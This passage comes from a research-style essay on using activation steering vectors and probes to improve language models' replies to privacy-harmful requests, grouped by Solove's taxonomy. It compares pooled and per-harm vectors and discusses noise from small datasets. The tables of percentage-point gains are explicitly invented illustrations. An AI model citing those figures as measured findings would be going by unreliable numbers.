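The following numbers are invented. Each cell shows the change in the share of appropriate replies, in percentage points.

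| Vector added | Surveillance | Disclosure | Distortion | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | +20 | +12 | +9 | −1 |
| Disclosure | +11 | +22 | +10 | −2 |
| Distortion | +8 | +10 | +18 | −1 |
| Pooled | +16 | +18 | +15 | −1 |
| Random (average of 20) | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Each harm's vector gains an average of 20 points on its own harm and 10 on another, while the pooled vector gains about 16 on each. This pattern suggests a shared component plus a separate one for each harm. If the gain is proportional to how far a push moves activations along the tested harm's own direction, a vector that gains 20 points on its own harm gains 20c on another, where c is the cosine between their directions. Here c is 0.5, and the formula for averages predicts a pooled gain of 20 × √(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 16.3.

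| Pattern | Own harm | Other harms | Pooled, 3 harms | Pooled, 16 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shared component with additions | 20 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Separate directions | 20 | 0 | 12 | 5 |

The full table might not match any row. Surveillance, interrogation and intrusion could form one group and the harms of dissemination another, much as the refusal directions in Gemma formed two groups. In that case, two or three vectors could achieve most of the effect of sixteen.

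The reading table could also differ from the steering table. If each vector detects only its own harm but all of them improve behaviour equally, a system could use sixteen probes and one steering vector. If one probe detects every harm but each vector improves behaviour only on its own harm, the system needs one probe and several steering vectors. However, high AUROCs on other harms don't prove that the directions coincide, because a probe can easily detect a strong signal even when its direction is poorly aligned with that signal.

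Separate vectors help only if something chooses between them. In the invented example, if a classifier picks the right harm with probability p, the expected gain is 20p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds the pooled vector's 16.3 only when p is above 0.63. This requirement can be hard to meet. In the study of photograph locations, Chen and colleagues' probe found the right level of disclosure only 54–59% of the time. With sixteen separate directions, p would only need to exceed 0.25.

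### The costs of splitting

Dividing a dataset by harm leaves fewer examples for each vector. Zhang, Niu and colleagues had 1,018 harmless texts, or about 64 per harm if evenly spread. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors computed from 5–30 examples varied widely, while those from 200–500 were almost identical.

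We can estimate how closely a vector computed from n examples matches the one that unlimited examples would give. If the differences from individual examples have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the expected cosine between the two vectors is about √(nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Pairs | ρ = 0.25 (most steerable behaviours) | ρ = 0.06 (least steerable) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
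| 60 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Whether this matters depends on how similar the harms' directions are. If the sixteen directions have cosines of 0.5 with one another, the pooled vector has a cosine of 0.73 with each, so even a noisy separate vector from 60 pairs is better. If their cosines are 0.9, the pooled vector's cosine with each rises to 0.95, which is better than a separate vector with a cosine of 0.89. When a separate vector is that noisy, the pooled vector is more accurate once the directions' cosines exceed about 0.8.

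The formula covers only noise that averages out. If most examples of blackmail mention photographs, more examples of the same kind won't remove photographs from the vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, 2025) tried to filter out irrelevant features by keeping only the dictionary entries that differed most between positive and negative examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best filtered difference vector beat the unfiltered one for five of six concepts, by 4–10 points. Some of these gains could be luck, because they had only 50 test prompts per concept and chose from four filter settings.

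More flexible methods can also do worse. When Wang and colleagues let each input combine any true cluster with any false one, instead of using fixed pairs, scores fell in all six models. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered them again. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) warns of overfitting in a method that learns a matrix instead of a vector. The matrix has nearly 17 million parameters for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation.

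A request can also involve several harms, as when someone asks for help secretly filming a neighbour and posting the video. Adding the vectors for all of them changes the model's activations more than adding one, which can disrupt the model, as it did when Xing and colleagues combined two privacy vectors. Scaling the sum back to the original length would limit the disruption but weaken the steering for each harm.

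Finally, the result depends on Solove's taxonomy, which he would now revise. Two people might label the same deepfake differently, and each disagreement mixes the examples used to build two vectors. Researchers should therefore have several people label each case and test the ambiguous ones separately. They should also repeat the analysis with the same examples grouped by Prosser's four torts where they apply, by the subject of the information, such as health or money, and at random into sixteen groups. A vector built from a random group should do no better on its own group than on the others, except by chance. If vectors had a larger advantage on their own groups when cases were grouped by subject than when they were grouped by harm, Solove's sixteen categories would be the wrong way to divide privacy for that model.
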